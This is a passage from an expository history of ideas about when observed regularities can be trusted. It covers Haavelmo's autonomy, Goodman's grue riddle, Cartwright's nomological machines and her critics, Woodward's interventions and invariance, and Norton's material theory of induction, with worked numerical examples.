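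Haavelmo also defined autonomy formally, by considering all the structures that the economy might conceivably have. The larger the part of them in which a relation would still hold, the greater its autonomy. He called a relation *confluent* if it combines two or more others, as the table combines the engine's push with the air's resistance. He noted that a confluent relation can never have more autonomy than the relations it combines.

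A relation's autonomy depends on which changes it would survive, including changes that haven't occurred. A relation with little autonomy can therefore stay constant as long as the changes that would break it don't happen. If nobody alters the car, the table can stay accurate for years and still be useless on the day somebody fits a roof box. Constancy and autonomy go together only if the relation can withstand the changes that are most likely to happen.

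His example from economics is a model in which prices rise when banks lend more than people save. A higher interest rate discourages borrowing and encourages saving, so a high enough rate makes prices fall. Suppose that for some years the banks raise the rate whenever lending exceeds saving, to protect their reserves. Prices and interest rates then rise together, and an economist could fit an equation that links them very closely. But if someone relied on this equation and raised the rate to push prices up, prices would fall, or at least rise more slowly. The equation held only because the banks had been raising the rate in response to excess lending, and this time the rate was raised for a different reason.

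The same mistake is easier to make when several quantities all change smoothly with time. Haavelmo showed that one can then fit almost any of them well as a function of another, without learning what would happen if somebody deliberately changed one.

Data alone cannot show which relations are autonomous, because an autonomous equation and a confluent one can have the same form and fit the same observations. Haavelmo wrote that economists have to judge, from what they know about the world, which relation would survive a change, and he called this an art. The American economist Robert Lucas made a later version of this argument famous in 1976, when he warned that relations estimated under one economic policy may fail under another because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. The philosopher James Woodward later built an account of explanation on a similar idea, which he called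 invariance.

### Goodman's new riddle

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that the same observations fit many patterns. Everyone discussed so far had assumed that people know which pattern they have observed, and had argued about whether it would continue.

His example uses an invented word, *grue*. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future date, say the start of 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If these cases support "all emeralds are green", they seem to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined in 2100 or later will be blue. No emerald would have to change colour, because those stones would have been blue all along.

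Goodman argued, as Norton explains, that "grue" can't be ruled out as a trick word just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition mentions one depends on which words one starts with. Let *bleen* mean blue if examined before 2100 and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100, otherwise bleen", so for her the definition of "green" would mention a date. A description can also mention a time and still be fit for prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the example of something happening within 30 milliseconds of the big bang, which physicists can reason about perfectly well.

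The problem does not need odd words. Suppose that a quantity has the values 1, 2 and 4 at times 0, 1 and 2. Two ordinary formulas fit all three exactly:

| Time t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^t | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 1 + t/2 + t²/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 16 | 56 |

By time 10 one forecast is eighteen times the other. A fourth observation would rule out at least one of these formulas, but others would remain. The expression t × (t − 1) × (t − 2) is zero at times 0, 1 and 2, so adding any multiple of it to either formula gives another formula that fits the first three points. If the fourth value is 8, then 1 + t/2 + t²/2 plus one sixth of that expression fits all four points and gives 176 at time 10. However many points there are, a similar addition will produce another curve that passes through all of them and diverges afterwards.

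Plotting the points on a logarithmic axis turns 2^t into a straight line, but anyone who extends that line has already decided that equal factors matter more than equal amounts. The plot therefore doesn't settle which pattern to project. The same choice arose over Neptune's distance and arises again when analysts fit rival curves to AI data.

### Entrenchment and the objection to it

Goodman called a description *projectible* if past cases can support it for future ones. He argued that "green" is projectible and "grue" is not because people have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in hardly any. He called this record of use *entrenchment*. When two hypotheses fit all the evidence but disagree about new cases, he said, people should project the one whose terms are much better entrenched. A new word can inherit entrenchment from an older word that applies to the same things, so science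 is not limited to its existing vocabulary.

Critics object that entrenchment is a fact about people, and that the words people have used do not affect what emeralds are like. The theory may correctly describe which predictions people find reasonable, but it does not show why these should come true more often. Goodman did not think that a theory of induction could do more. In his view, people justify rules of inference and the particular inferences they accept by checking each against the other and adjusting both until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) credits him with describing this procedure, which later philosophers named *reflective equilibrium*.

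Even so, entrenchment gives little help with the patterns in this history. Astronomers had used the Titius-Bode rule for over seventy years when it failed at Neptune. Nobody had made predictions with Balmer's fractions before 1885, yet they worked for every further line that Vogel and Huggins had measured. The numbers 1, 2 and 4 fit both an exponential and a quadratic formula, and scientists have used both kinds of formula for centuries, so neither has a much better record of use.

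Norton argues instead that "green" and "grue" are perfectly symmetrical only if one leaves out nearly everything else that people know. Chemists know that traces of chromium or vanadium make emeralds green, and they have no reason to think that these would colour a stone differently because somebody first looked at it in 2100. A determined sceptic could restore the symmetry by redefining the terms of chemistry and optics, and then everything else in science. But Norton says the two descriptions would then probably state the same facts in different words, leaving nothing to choose between. On this view, Goodman refuted the idea that people can project any pattern at all just by counting cases. Norton sets aside Hume's older problem and does not claim to have answered it.

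Ordinary knowledge can help us choose between the two curves when both fit the same counts. A biologist who starts with one cell, and knows that every cell splits once an hour, will count 1, 2 and 4 and expect 1,024 after ten hours. A cook who makes straight cuts in a pancake to get as many pieces as possible will also count 1, 2 and 4, but ten cuts can give him at most 56 pieces. Each new cut can cross each earlier one only once, so the third cut adds at most three pieces and the tenth at most ten. Neither person needs to know the complete mechanism. The biologist needs to know only that each cell divides and that division will stop when the food runs out, not how a cell divides.

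## Nancy Cartwright on where regularities come from, and her critics, 1983 to 2003

The biologist who counts dividing cells can extend her pattern because she knows what cells do and what will stop them. Between 1983 and 1999, the American philosopher Nancy Cartwright developed a general account of regularities that fits such cases. She concluded that a regularity lasts only while a suitable arrangement of things keeps producing it. Her critics, many of them philosophers of physics, replied that the basic laws of nature hold everywhere without any such arrangement.

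### Laws that describe and laws that explain

In *How the Laws of Physics Lie*, Cartwright (1983) distinguished *phenomenological laws*, which describe what happens in a particular kind of situation, from *fundamental laws*, such as Newton's law of gravitation, which explain many kinds of situation by one simple principle. One of her examples of a phenomenological law is Fick's law, from 1855, which relates how fast a substance spreads through a mixture, such as sugar through still water, to how steeply its concentration changes from place to place. Engineers can measure and use this relation without explaining what the molecules are doing.

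In 1983 Cartwright trusted observed patterns more than the theory behind them. She thought phenomenological laws could be true of the situations they describe, whereas fundamental laws, read as statements of what objects do, are false. In *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, an essay in her book of that year, she quotes a textbook on American knife fish, which often swim by rippling a long fin and hide during the day. There are probably exceptions, but the passage does describe the fish. She argued that the law of gravitation doesn't describe the behaviour of bodies even roughly.

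Cartwright trusted each phenomenological law only in the kind of situation it fitted, and she thought nature was best described by a vast number of such laws. Fick's law, for example, gives the right flow only when differences in concentration are the only cause. If the temperature also varies from place to place, this can make the liquid flow too, and the engineer needs an extra term. An engineer who has tested Fick's law only in a tank at an even temperature therefore has no reason yet to trust it in a tank heated at one end.

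### Why the law of gravitation misdescribes charged bodies

According to Newton's law of gravitation, two bodies with masses M and m a distance r apart attract each other with a force of GMm/r², where G is a constant. Coulomb's law gives a force of the same form between electric charges, except that like charges repel.

By Newton's law, two one-kilogram balls a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ newtons. Removing about 540 million electrons from each ball leaves both positively charged, and the electric repulsion cancels the attraction. Removing twice as many makes the repulsion four times the attraction, so the balls push each other apart. In both cases, the law of gravitation alone gives the wrong force between the balls. The error is far greater inside an atom, where the electric force between an electron and a proton is about 2 × 10³⁹ times the gravitational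 force.

The obvious repair is to add a condition limiting the law to bodies on which only gravity acts. Philosophers call this a *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") condition. Cartwright accepted that the repaired law is true, but it no longer covers the charged balls, and physicists use gravitation to explain what happens to charged bodies too. She concluded that a fundamental law cannot both be true and explain complicated cases.

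Most physicists would answer that both forces are present and add up. Mill had said similarly that a body pushed north and east at once travels exactly as far in each direction as the separate forces would have carried it. Cartwright objected that a body pulled equally left and right doesn't move at all, so it is odd to say it has moved several feet each way. In 1983 she held that only the total force is real and its supposed parts exist only in the calculation.

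Because people's intuitions about forces differ, Cartwright added an example from the carbon atom. Physicists calculate its lowest energy levels in stages. When they take full account of the electrical repulsion between electrons, they get three levels. Including the effects of the electrons' spin then splits the lowest level into three, for a total of five. The original lowest level is not one of the five, so the atom never has the level that electrical repulsion alone would produce.

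John Earman, John Roberts and Sheldon Smith defended the law of gravitation in *Ceteris Paribus Lost* (2002). They argued that it describes a force, not how a body will move. To predict a motion, someone must also assume which other forces act. If she wrongly assumes that the bodies have no charge, her prediction fails because of that assumption, not because of the law. They also pointed out that people measure partial forces all the time. A bathroom scale shows the pull of gravity on a person, even though the total force on someone standing still is zero.

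This is a good answer for forces. By 1994 Cartwright herself had written that a force contributes its own component to a body's acceleration even when other causes are at work. But the answer relies on a rule for adding forces, and other fields often have no similar rule for combining causes. Another of the 1983 essays, *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much*, uses the example of cooking potatoes. Adding salt to the water shortens the cooking time, and cooking at a higher altitude lengthens it. Neither rule gives the cooking time in salted water at high altitude.

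### Capacities

In 1983 Cartwright considered reading fundamental laws as claims about the powers of things, but she thought nobody had a satisfactory theory of such powers. She adopted this reading in *Nature's Capacities and their Measurement* (1989). A *capacity*, in her sense, is a thing's stable power to contribute to an effect, whatever else is acting. Two charged balls keep their capacity to attract each other by gravity even while electric repulsion cancels the attraction, so on this reading the law of gravitation is true.

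She developed the idea in *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, a chapter of her book *The Dappled World* (1999). The same capacity can lead to opposite results in different surroundings. Two electrons repel each other, but her colleague Towfic Shomar designed a device in which the repulsion brings them closer together. One electron stays locked inside a cylinder that is open at one end. The repulsion drives the other electron out through the opening, and a magnetic field then bends its path into a side chamber, closer to the first electron than where it started. Similarly, taxes normally raise prices, but the economist Harold Hotelling showed that if two goods interact in both production and consumption, a tax on one can lower its price.

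Knowing a thing's capacities can therefore help someone decide what to try, even if it doesn't let her predict the result. In an interview with The Philosophers' Magazine, Cartwright described trying to get a pin out of a crack between floorboards. Nobody has an exact model of that pin in that crack, but people know that magnets attract pins, so it makes sense to try a magnet, and sometimes it works.

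Her camellia example shows the same limitation. She planted camellias in composted manure that was rich but still warm. Camellias like rich soil, but heat harms their roots. She knew both facts and still couldn't predict what would happen. When many of the plants died, she could explain their deaths by the heat.

Physics does better because physicists know capacities more precisely. Cartwright compared the capacity of a charged body with her own irritability. Her family knows she is irritable only because they have seen her irritated, but physicists can establish that a body is charged without waiting for it to repel anything. They also have a formula for the strength of the repulsion and a rule for combining it with other forces. Even so, they can't predict how the body will move without specifying its surroundings.

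### The parts of a nomological machine

Cartwright called the parts and surroundings that together produce a regularity a *nomological machine*, from the Greek word for law. The pump that fills the engineer's tank meets every condition in her definition.

The machine must have a "fixed (enough) arrangement of components, or factors". The pump fills the tank only when someone has connected the pump, pipe and tank in the right order. Cartwright remarks that resistors and capacitors thrown together in a paper bag will not conduct a current.

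The components must also have "stable (enough) capacities". The pump must keep delivering 200 litres an hour, and the steel must keep holding water.

All this has to happen in "the right sort of stable (enough) environment". Here the environment must supply electricity, and nobody can drill holes in the tank. Cartwright calls the absence or exclusion of outside disturbances *shielding*. A battery's casing shields it, and the battery will probably not work if the casing is pierced.

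Finally, the machine gives rise to regular behaviour "with repeated operation". It takes many strokes of the pump to make the water rise by 2 centimetres every hour. Pemberton and Cartwright (2014) later noted, in *Ceteris paribus laws need machines to generate them*, that some arrangements run through their characteristic process only once. A seed, for example, germinates once, but other seeds of the same kind repeat the process.

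The word "enough" appears three times because a machine does not have to be perfect. Cartwright's old bicycle was a loosely tuned machine, but it still behaved regularly. A leak of 2 litres an hour would slow the rise in the tank by 1%, which would rarely matter except to someone measuring fractions of a millimetre.

### Kepler's ellipses

Cartwright's main example is Kepler's discovery that Mars travels in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The parts of the machine are the Sun and the planet, both treated as point masses. The planet's path depends on an attraction towards the Sun, and Newton worked out how that attraction must vary with distance.

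In modern notation, let r be the planet's distance from the Sun and φ the angle it has covered since its closest approach. An ellipse then has the equation

1/r = c × (1 + e cos φ),

where the constants c and e fix its size and shape. For any force F that points towards or away from the Sun, the laws of motion give

F = −(l² / (m r²)) × (d²(1/r)/dφ² + 1/r).

Here l is the planet's angular momentum, which measures its motion around the Sun and stays constant as long as nothing pulls the planet sideways. Differentiating 1/r twice gives −c e cos φ. Adding 1/r cancels that term and leaves only c, so

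F = −(l² c / m) / r².

The force must therefore fall with the square of the distance, as in F = −GMm/r². Newton also showed that such a force can produce an elliptical orbit.

The derivation shows why the machine needs shielding. If a third body pulled the planet sideways, l would change, and if any further force acted, the planet's path would no longer be exactly an ellipse. Nothing shields the planets from such disturbances, but they are so much lighter than the Sun that their pull on one another is comparatively weak. By a rough calculation, even when Jupiter is closest to Mars, it pulls Mars only about one six-thousandth as hard as the Sun does. The path of Mars is therefore slightly off an ellipse, but close enough for Kepler to have found the pattern.

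### Neptune as a missing part of the machine

At its closest, Neptune pulls on Uranus about one six-thousandth as hard as the Sun does, and by the 1840s astronomers had measured the effect on Uranus's path.

The physicist Richard Feynman treated the discovery of Neptune as a triumph for the law of gravitation. People trusted the law, so when Uranus did not move as predicted, they searched for another object and found it. Cartwright thought the discovery corrected a wrong description of the planetary machine, in which astronomers had assumed that only the known bodies disturbed Uranus. She granted that the search relied on these particular masses attracting each other but, in her view, it did not require all masses everywhere to do so.

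The same strategy failed with Mercury. Its orbit also departed slightly from the calculations, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, but nobody ever found one. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the difference with a new theory of gravity, general relativity. A break in a pattern does not by itself show whether someone has left out a part or misjudged what the known parts can do.

### Why regularities last only while a machine runs

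Cartwright supports her general conclusion by challenging the reader to pick any regularity that people consider highly reliable and think they understand. She predicts that the explanation will describe a nomological machine, or that the machine will be so simple, like a lever, that nobody thinks to mention it. In a short summary of *The Dappled World*, she adds that poorly shielded machines produce "shaky regularities". Since suitable conditions seem to be rare, she expects most of nature to be irregular with patches of order, which is why the title calls the world *dappled*.

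Cartwright's evidence comes from regularities that people understand, and understanding a regularity usually means knowing the parts that produce it. This evidence therefore cannot show that every regularity has a machine behind it. Claims about capacities also describe regularities, for instance that all electrons repel one another, and she does not look for a further machine to explain each of these.

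The conclusion is more secure for patterns that plainly depend on an arrangement, such as orbits, water levels and crop yields. These patterns will continue as long as the arrangement, the capacities and the shielding last, and may stop or change when any of the three fails. An unexplained pattern is not necessarily about to end. The steady rise in the cistern is evidence that some unknown machine has been running well, even though the owner cannot check its parts.

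In *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws* (1994), Cartwright describes a case in which good measurements could have misled people about how far a pattern extends. Pulses of light normally widen as they travel down an optical fibre, until they overlap and destroy the message. But the light also changes how the glass bends it, and under the right conditions this effect cancels the widening. When researchers first tested the idea in 1980, the available fibres and lasers happened to meet those conditions. Someone who knew only those experiments might have concluded that pulses keep their shape in all fibres of that quality, and more tests with the same equipment would not have revealed the mistake, because the result also depended on the power and frequency of the laser.

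Cartwright's account therefore implies that before extending a pattern to new conditions, we should find out what arrangement produces it and what could disturb that arrangement. Haavelmo drew a similar lesson from his car. Not all the objections to Cartwright's philosophy undermine this advice.

### The banknote in the wind

In the 1994 paper, Cartwright wrote that she had misidentified her opponent in 1983. She now opposed *fundamentalism*, her term for the belief that the laws of physics that hold in laboratories hold everywhere and govern everything. She no longer objected to the view that scientific laws are true.

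Cartwright knows that she can drop a pound coin from an upstairs window into her daughter's hands, but probably not a paper tissue. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath imagined a harder case, in which the wind carries a thousand-dollar bill across St Stephen's Square in Vienna, and noted that no physicist could say where it would land. Newton's second law, F = ma, gives the acceleration a of a body of mass m from the total force F on it. Mechanics provides the force of gravity on the bill but has no formula for the push of the wind.

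An airflow expert would first ask whether the banknote is flat or folded, crisp or crumpled. The expert might then produce a useful model, but Cartwright doubted that this would work for most real cases, or that such a model would rest on Newton's laws. Success with aeroplanes doesn't resolve these doubts, because engineers build planes to fit models they know work, while a banknote can be any shape.

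A fundamentalist replies that wind consists of molecules and that each molecule exerts an ordinary force on the banknote. Cartwright said this assumes what needs proving. She would accept it once someone had a model of the wind that assigned forces by systematic rules and predicted the right motions. On her view, F = ma holds for bodies whose motion has causes that mechanics can represent, and nobody will know whether the banknote is one of them until there is such a model.

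The philosopher Peter Lipton fairly summarized Cartwright's evidence, which is that physicists have precise models for only a limited range of cases, mostly in laboratories, because they have tried to model many others and failed. He added that there could still be a complete set of laws, which people may never know.

### Whether laboratory success supports universal laws

In *For Fundamentalism*, Carl Hoefer (2002) argued that physicists have found equations that are true, or very nearly true, wherever anyone can check them. His first example is the hydrogen atom. The attraction between its proton and electron suggests that they should collide, so it doesn't explain why the atom is stable. The Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, can be solved exactly for hydrogen, and the solution gives a stable atom and the right energies for the spectral lines that Balmer had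 fitted with his fractions. Hoefer could not see what capacities of the proton and electron, described without the equation, would explain these results. Nobody can solve the equation exactly for larger atoms, but he attributed this to the difficulty of the mathematics and saw no sign that a different law takes over.

His second example is gravity, the area of physics where he found fundamentalism most clearly plausible. No shield can block gravity, and unsupported objects fall everywhere people have looked. Physicists testing gravity therefore cannot create an environment where it alone operates, so it is harder to attribute the law's success to careful shielding.

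Lawrence Sklar reached a similar conclusion in *Dappled Theories in a Uniform World* (2003). He accepted that scientists need many concepts and methods to describe nature, but saw good reason to think that the basic laws of physics still apply in all the cases those methods cover.

Cartwright replies that physicists test a law by excluding every influence they cannot model, so their successes support only the claim that the law holds when nothing outside the theory interferes. They have no test of the broader claim that it holds without that condition. In the interview she called this a question of "how big an induction you want to make". She compared her position with Hume's writing on religion. Someone already certain that a good God made the world can find reasons for its suffering, but nobody would infer such a God from the world as it looks. Similarly, someone already certain of universal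 laws can explain why science covers only patches of nature, but the patches themselves are evidence for a dappled world.

The hydrogen example is less decisive than Hoefer suggests. The exact solution is for a proton and an electron with nothing else nearby, which is itself a shielded system. It also leaves out relativity and the electron's spin, which split hydrogen's red line into a close pair. Balmer gave the line's wavelength as 6562 ångströms, and the pair is about 0.14 ångströms apart. This correction fits Hoefer's view, though, because it came from better equations, and he expects physicists to replace today's equations with better ones. Gravity gives him a stronger case than hydrogen, as he himself thought.

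The practical lesson holds even if Hoefer and Sklar are right, because universal laws would not make the paths of planets universal. A heavy star passing through the solar system would ruin Kepler's ellipses without any change in the law of gravitation. To calculate the new paths without waiting to observe them, someone would need to know both the law and the new arrangement of bodies, not just the old pattern.

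### Whether "other things being equal" empties a law of content

Suppose the owner of the cistern claims that the water will rise by 2 centimetres an hour, other things being equal. If the water stops rising, he can say that other things were not equal. Unless he has said beforehand what would count as a disturbance, no gauge reading could prove him wrong. Geert Keil notes in *How the Ceteris Paribus Laws of Physics Lie* that a law with such a clause must mean more than that all Fs are Gs unless they are not.

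Earman and Roberts had pressed this objection in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (1999), and they repeated it with Smith in 2002. If scientists can list the conditions, the clause is merely an abbreviation. For example, a metal bar lengthens in proportion to its rise in temperature, unless someone hammers on one end, a rigid case encloses it, and so on. The list looks endless, but physics can state it as a single condition, that no outside stress acts on the bar's surface. If nobody could ever list the conditions, Earman and colleagues argue, the claim is untestable and has no place in a scientific theory.

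One of Cartwright's own examples from 1983 partly supports her critics. Snell's law gives the angle at which light bends on entering a material. An optics textbook states the law without qualification on page 21, but some 500 pages later the reader learns that it holds only for materials whose optical properties are the same in every direction. In other materials, the light generally splits into two rays. Cartwright used this to show that ceteris paribus really means "other things being right". The example also shows that physicists were eventually able to say what "right" meant.

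But a rule can still have a clear meaning when its list of exceptions is unfinished. Lange (2002) gives the example of a rule that only aristocrats became officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless a man had an aristocratic patron, committed fraud, showed unusual gallantry as a sailor, "or something like that". People understand this rule well enough to tell a genuine exception from a case that refutes it.

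Cartwright replied to her critics in the same journal issue with *In favour of laws that are not ceteris paribus after all*. According to Earman and colleagues, she accepts strict laws that state which capacities a kind of system has, and holds that only laws about behaviour need a ceteris paribus condition.

Her later paper with John Pemberton offers more practical help. Pemberton and Cartwright argue that the condition must always include the successful operation of a particular machine. The ancient Romans knew that malaria was more common near swamps and blamed bad air. The machine that actually spreads malaria involves an infected mosquito biting a person. Once people knew this, they could tell that spraying a swamp works only if the spray disrupts that process, for instance by killing mosquitoes, and that a net over the bed can work too. Pemberton and Cartwright acknowledge that they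 have given only one necessary part of the condition.

Earman and colleagues deny that Kepler's ellipse is a law, because physicists derive it from real laws plus the assumption that no other body matters. Cartwright calls it a law but says that it depends on a shielded machine. On either account, anyone who wants to rely on the ellipse has to check for other bodies.

But the objection would weaken the practical lesson if people used "while the machine keeps running" the way the cistern's owner used "other things being equal". The advice is empty unless the person using it can name at least some of the machine's parts, and some things that could disturb it, before the pattern breaks.

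### Whether capacities add anything to a summary of regularities

Followers of Hume object that nobody has ever observed a capacity. Cartwright states their argument herself in *The Dappled World*. If an engineer says that a pump has the capacity to move 200 litres an hour, the engineer's reasons must come from what this pump and others like it have done. The engineer could state those facts directly and leave out the capacity, which is at best a convenient abbreviation for them.

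A more sophisticated Humean can accept talk of capacities. The American philosopher David Lewis proposed that the laws of nature belong to whichever summary of everything that happens best combines simplicity with information. Earman and colleagues suggest that someone could accept this and still find it useful to describe the laws as claims about capacities. Which capacities things have would then depend entirely on how things behave. Cartwright disagrees because she thinks no list of regular behaviour, however long, can settle what capacities there are.

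Cartwright gives two main replies. First, she argues that the Humean has no pure observations to start from. People experience houses and aspirins as things they already understand through what those things can do, rather than inferring them from patches of colour. Even redness involves a capacity to look a certain way in normal light. Second, scientists need the concept of capacities in order to state their predictions. To calculate how two charged bodies will move, a physicist must assume that nothing stops either body from exerting its force, that no other force acts on them, and that everything affecting their motion can count as a force. Cartwright thinks nobody can express these assumptions by listing positions, speeds and other measurable quantities.

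These replies show that scientists do reason in terms of capacities, but they do not show that a Humean could never translate that reasoning into claims about regularities. The dispute makes little difference to how far we should trust a pattern. Suppose the engineer has tested the pump on a bench, cut its power and run it against different pressures. A Humean and a follower of Cartwright would both say that she knows more than the owner of the cistern, and both would make the same forecast from her results. The Humean would add only that she knows more because she has observed the parts in many other settings.

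### Whether anyone can judge "stable enough" in advance

The most serious difficulty for the practical lesson is the word "enough". If an arrangement counts as stable enough whenever the regularity continued, and not stable enough whenever it failed, the definition fits every outcome and cannot guide a forecast. Keil makes a related complaint about ceteris paribus clauses in general. He writes that philosophers make no real progress until they can specify the missing conditions independently or give a finite list of what could defeat the law.

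Glymour argued in *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses* that evidence can verify or refute at least some ceteris paribus claims "in the limit", as it keeps accumulating. That answers the charge that such claims have no testable content, but, as with Reichenbach's defence of induction, there is no date by which the investigator will know the answer.

Pemberton and Cartwright come closer to an answer when they say that knowing a machine's parts gives a principled way to identify possible disturbances, such as a power cut to the engineer's pump. This works for disturbances that the known parts suggest. But an astronomer in 1800 could have listed every body then known to pull on Uranus, calculated the effect of each, and still left out Neptune, which nobody had discovered.

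Someone who knows the parts can also work out how large a disturbance would have to be to matter, even if she cannot foresee its source. The engineer can calculate today that a loss of 20 litres an hour, from any cause, would slow the rise from 2 centimetres an hour to 1.8. If her forecast can tolerate an error of that size, she has defined "stable enough" before the event. She still has to judge how likely a larger loss is, because the calculation does not show this.

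## Degrees of stability and the transfer of findings to new conditions, 1997 to 2022

By the late 1990s, Cartwright and her critics had argued for years about whether a pattern that holds only under certain conditions should be called a law. Other philosophers of science came to think the label mattered less than how much change a pattern would survive and which changes would end it. The engineer can already say both about the rise of the water in her tank. These philosophers also took up the practical problem of how to apply a finding established in one place to another where nobody has tested it.

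### Mitchell's scale of stability

In 1997 Sandra Mitchell, an American philosopher of biology, proposed that philosophers stop sorting general truths into laws and everything else. One of her examples is Mendel's law of segregation. An animal or plant that reproduces sexually carries two versions of most genes and passes on one of them in each egg or sperm cell. According to Mendel's law, each version goes into half of the cells. The law did not hold before sexual reproduction evolved, and sexual reproduction might never have evolved. The law still has exceptions, because some gene versions end up in far more than half of the cells. It does not qualify as a law if laws must hold everywhere and always, but plant breeders and geneticists rely on it.

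Cartwright, in *The Dethronement of Laws in Science*, describes Mitchell's alternative as a sliding scale. Every general truth depends on some conditions, but some conditions hold more widely and last longer than others. The basic laws of physics are near the stable end, and Mendel's law is further along. The claim that all the coins in a certain coat are copper is near the other end, because adding a single silver coin would make it false.

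A pattern's place on this scale, like its autonomy in Haavelmo's sense, is not enough to decide whether to rely on it in a particular case. Even an unstable pattern can last while conditions stay the same, as the coins in the coat may all be copper for years if nobody wears it.

### What counts as an intervention

The American philosopher James Woodward argued in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000) that a generalisation explains something only if it shows how one quantity would change if somebody changed another in a special way, which he called an *intervention*. A relation has *invariance* if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on its own quantities.

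Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a drug cures an infection, so she gives it to some patients and withholds it from others. Her decision counts as an intervention if it meets four conditions:

1. Her decision alone changes whether a patient takes the drug.
2. The claim she is testing predicts that this change will make a difference to recovery.
3. Her decision affects recovery only through the drug. It fails this condition if patients find out that they are getting the treatment and the hope itself helps them recover.
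4. Her decision has no connection with other causes of recovery. It fails this condition if the patients who get the drug were healthier to begin with.

The drug may still work in several steps, for instance by killing bacteria, because those steps belong to the path she is testing.

An intervention does not have to be deliberate. A flood or a clerical error counts as one if it meets the conditions, and scientists call such an event a natural experiment.

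The definition can help the doctor find out whether the drug works, though it may look circular because it explains causes by means of interventions, which are themselves causes. She can check the four conditions without already knowing the answer, because she needs to know only about other causes, such as how her patients came to be in each group. Woodward accepts that he has not reduced causation to anything simpler.

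### The barometer and the spring

Woodward's barometer example shows why he needed the idea. In it, atmospheric pressure is the only cause of both storms and the barometer's reading, and the reading has no effect on storms. Someone who watches the dial can forecast storms well. To find out whether the dial causes them, she uses a random number generator to choose a high or low reading, moves the dial there and nails it in place. She repeats this many times.

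Suppose that before the experiment the dial read low on 30% of days. Storms followed 80% of low readings and 10% of high ones, or 31% of all readings. Once random numbers set the dial, storms follow 31% of low readings and 31% of high ones. The dial no longer predicts storms, and fixing it at "high" does not prevent them.

The original pattern may have been very stable in other respects, holding in summer and winter and for barometers in both brass and wooden cases. Woodward distinguishes such background changes from changes in the quantities the pattern relates, here the barometer reading and the storms. However many background changes a pattern survives, it is causal only if it also survives some interventions on one of those quantities.

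His example of a relation that does is Hooke's law, according to which the force a spring exerts is proportional to how far someone has stretched it:

F = kx,

where x is the extension and k is the stiffness of the spring. (Physicists often add a minus sign because the force pulls in the opposite direction.) A spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre pulls back with 10 newtons when stretched by 10 centimetres, and with 20 newtons when stretched by 20. Anyone can choose an extension and get the force that the formula predicts. If she stretches the spring much too far, though, the metal deforms permanently and the formula fails.

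For Woodward, a relation with such exceptions is causal and explanatory within its range, even though it doesn't hold for every spring or at every extension. On the old view, it had to be either a disguised law or an accident. Invariance also comes in degrees. One relation is more invariant than another if it holds under every change that the other does, and under some further changes.

Many pairs of relations cannot be ranked in this way. One spring may withstand heat but not a long stretch, while another may withstand a long stretch but not heat. An engineer choosing between them needs to know whether the spring will be in an oven or under a heavy load.

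### Whether a forecaster who only watches needs invariance

Someone who reads a barometer to decide whether to take an umbrella needs only that air pressure keeps moving the dial and bringing storms. She never moves the dial herself, so it doesn't matter to her whether the dial causes storms, and the relation between the two need not be invariant in Woodward's sense.

But other people can change things without telling her. Near sea level, air pressure falls by about 12 hectopascals for every 100 metres of height, so if someone moves the barometer to a house 200 metres up the hill, the reading falls by about 24 hectopascals. At a fixed spot, a fall that large within a day would signal a violent storm, so her forecast is now wrong even though she has not intervened in anything.

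The same can happen when people start to use an indicator for a new purpose. A school inspector can judge teaching by exam results for years. If a ministry then pays schools according to those results, teachers may coach pupils for the exam, and results may rise without any improvement in teaching. The ministry's change has then broken the link the inspector relied on, even though he only observed the results.

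A forecaster therefore needs her pattern to hold under the changes that other people and nature are likely to make during the forecast period. Some of these changes affect the indicator, as when someone moves the barometer. Others affect the background conditions, as the roof box did for Haavelmo's driver. If she forecasts for someone who plans to change one of the quantities, she also needs to know whether the relation will still hold when they do.

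But knowing the causes does not always produce a better forecast. The British econometrician David Hendry recommends simple models that adapt quickly to the latest data, because he thinks economies change so much that yesterday's accurate causal model will not be true today. Before the roof box, the driver's table correctly gave 30 metres per second for one pedal position, but with the box the car does only 25. If she keeps using the table, she will be wrong by 5 metres per second every day. Someone who knows nothing about cars and predicts the same speed as yesterday will be wrong by 5 on the first day and right from then on.

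This method works because it recovers quickly from a break, but it cannot predict one. It suits a shopkeeper who orders stock every week and can correct last week's mistake. It is much less suitable for a government that has to decide now on a power station for 2040, because the error will not show until long after the money is spent.

### Norton's material theory

Woodward's account describes what a forecaster needs, but not what entitles her to expect it in cases nobody has observed. The philosopher John Norton, who had answered Goodman's riddle by appealing to what chemists know about emeralds, thinks that the entitlement always comes from facts of that sort. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences:

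- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

Both inferences have the same form, "some As are B, therefore all As are B". The first is so secure that chemists publish the melting points of elements after measuring a few samples, but the second is weak. Mill noticed that a single case sometimes supports a general conclusion, while in other situations many cases do not. He wrote that whoever could explain this had solved the problem of induction.

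Norton argues that limiting the general rule to uniform things does not repair it, because nothing is uniform in every respect. Samples of bismuth differ in shape and location, and nobody can say which respects matter without mentioning facts about bismuth. If "uniform" just means "of the kind for which the rule works", the repaired rule is circular.

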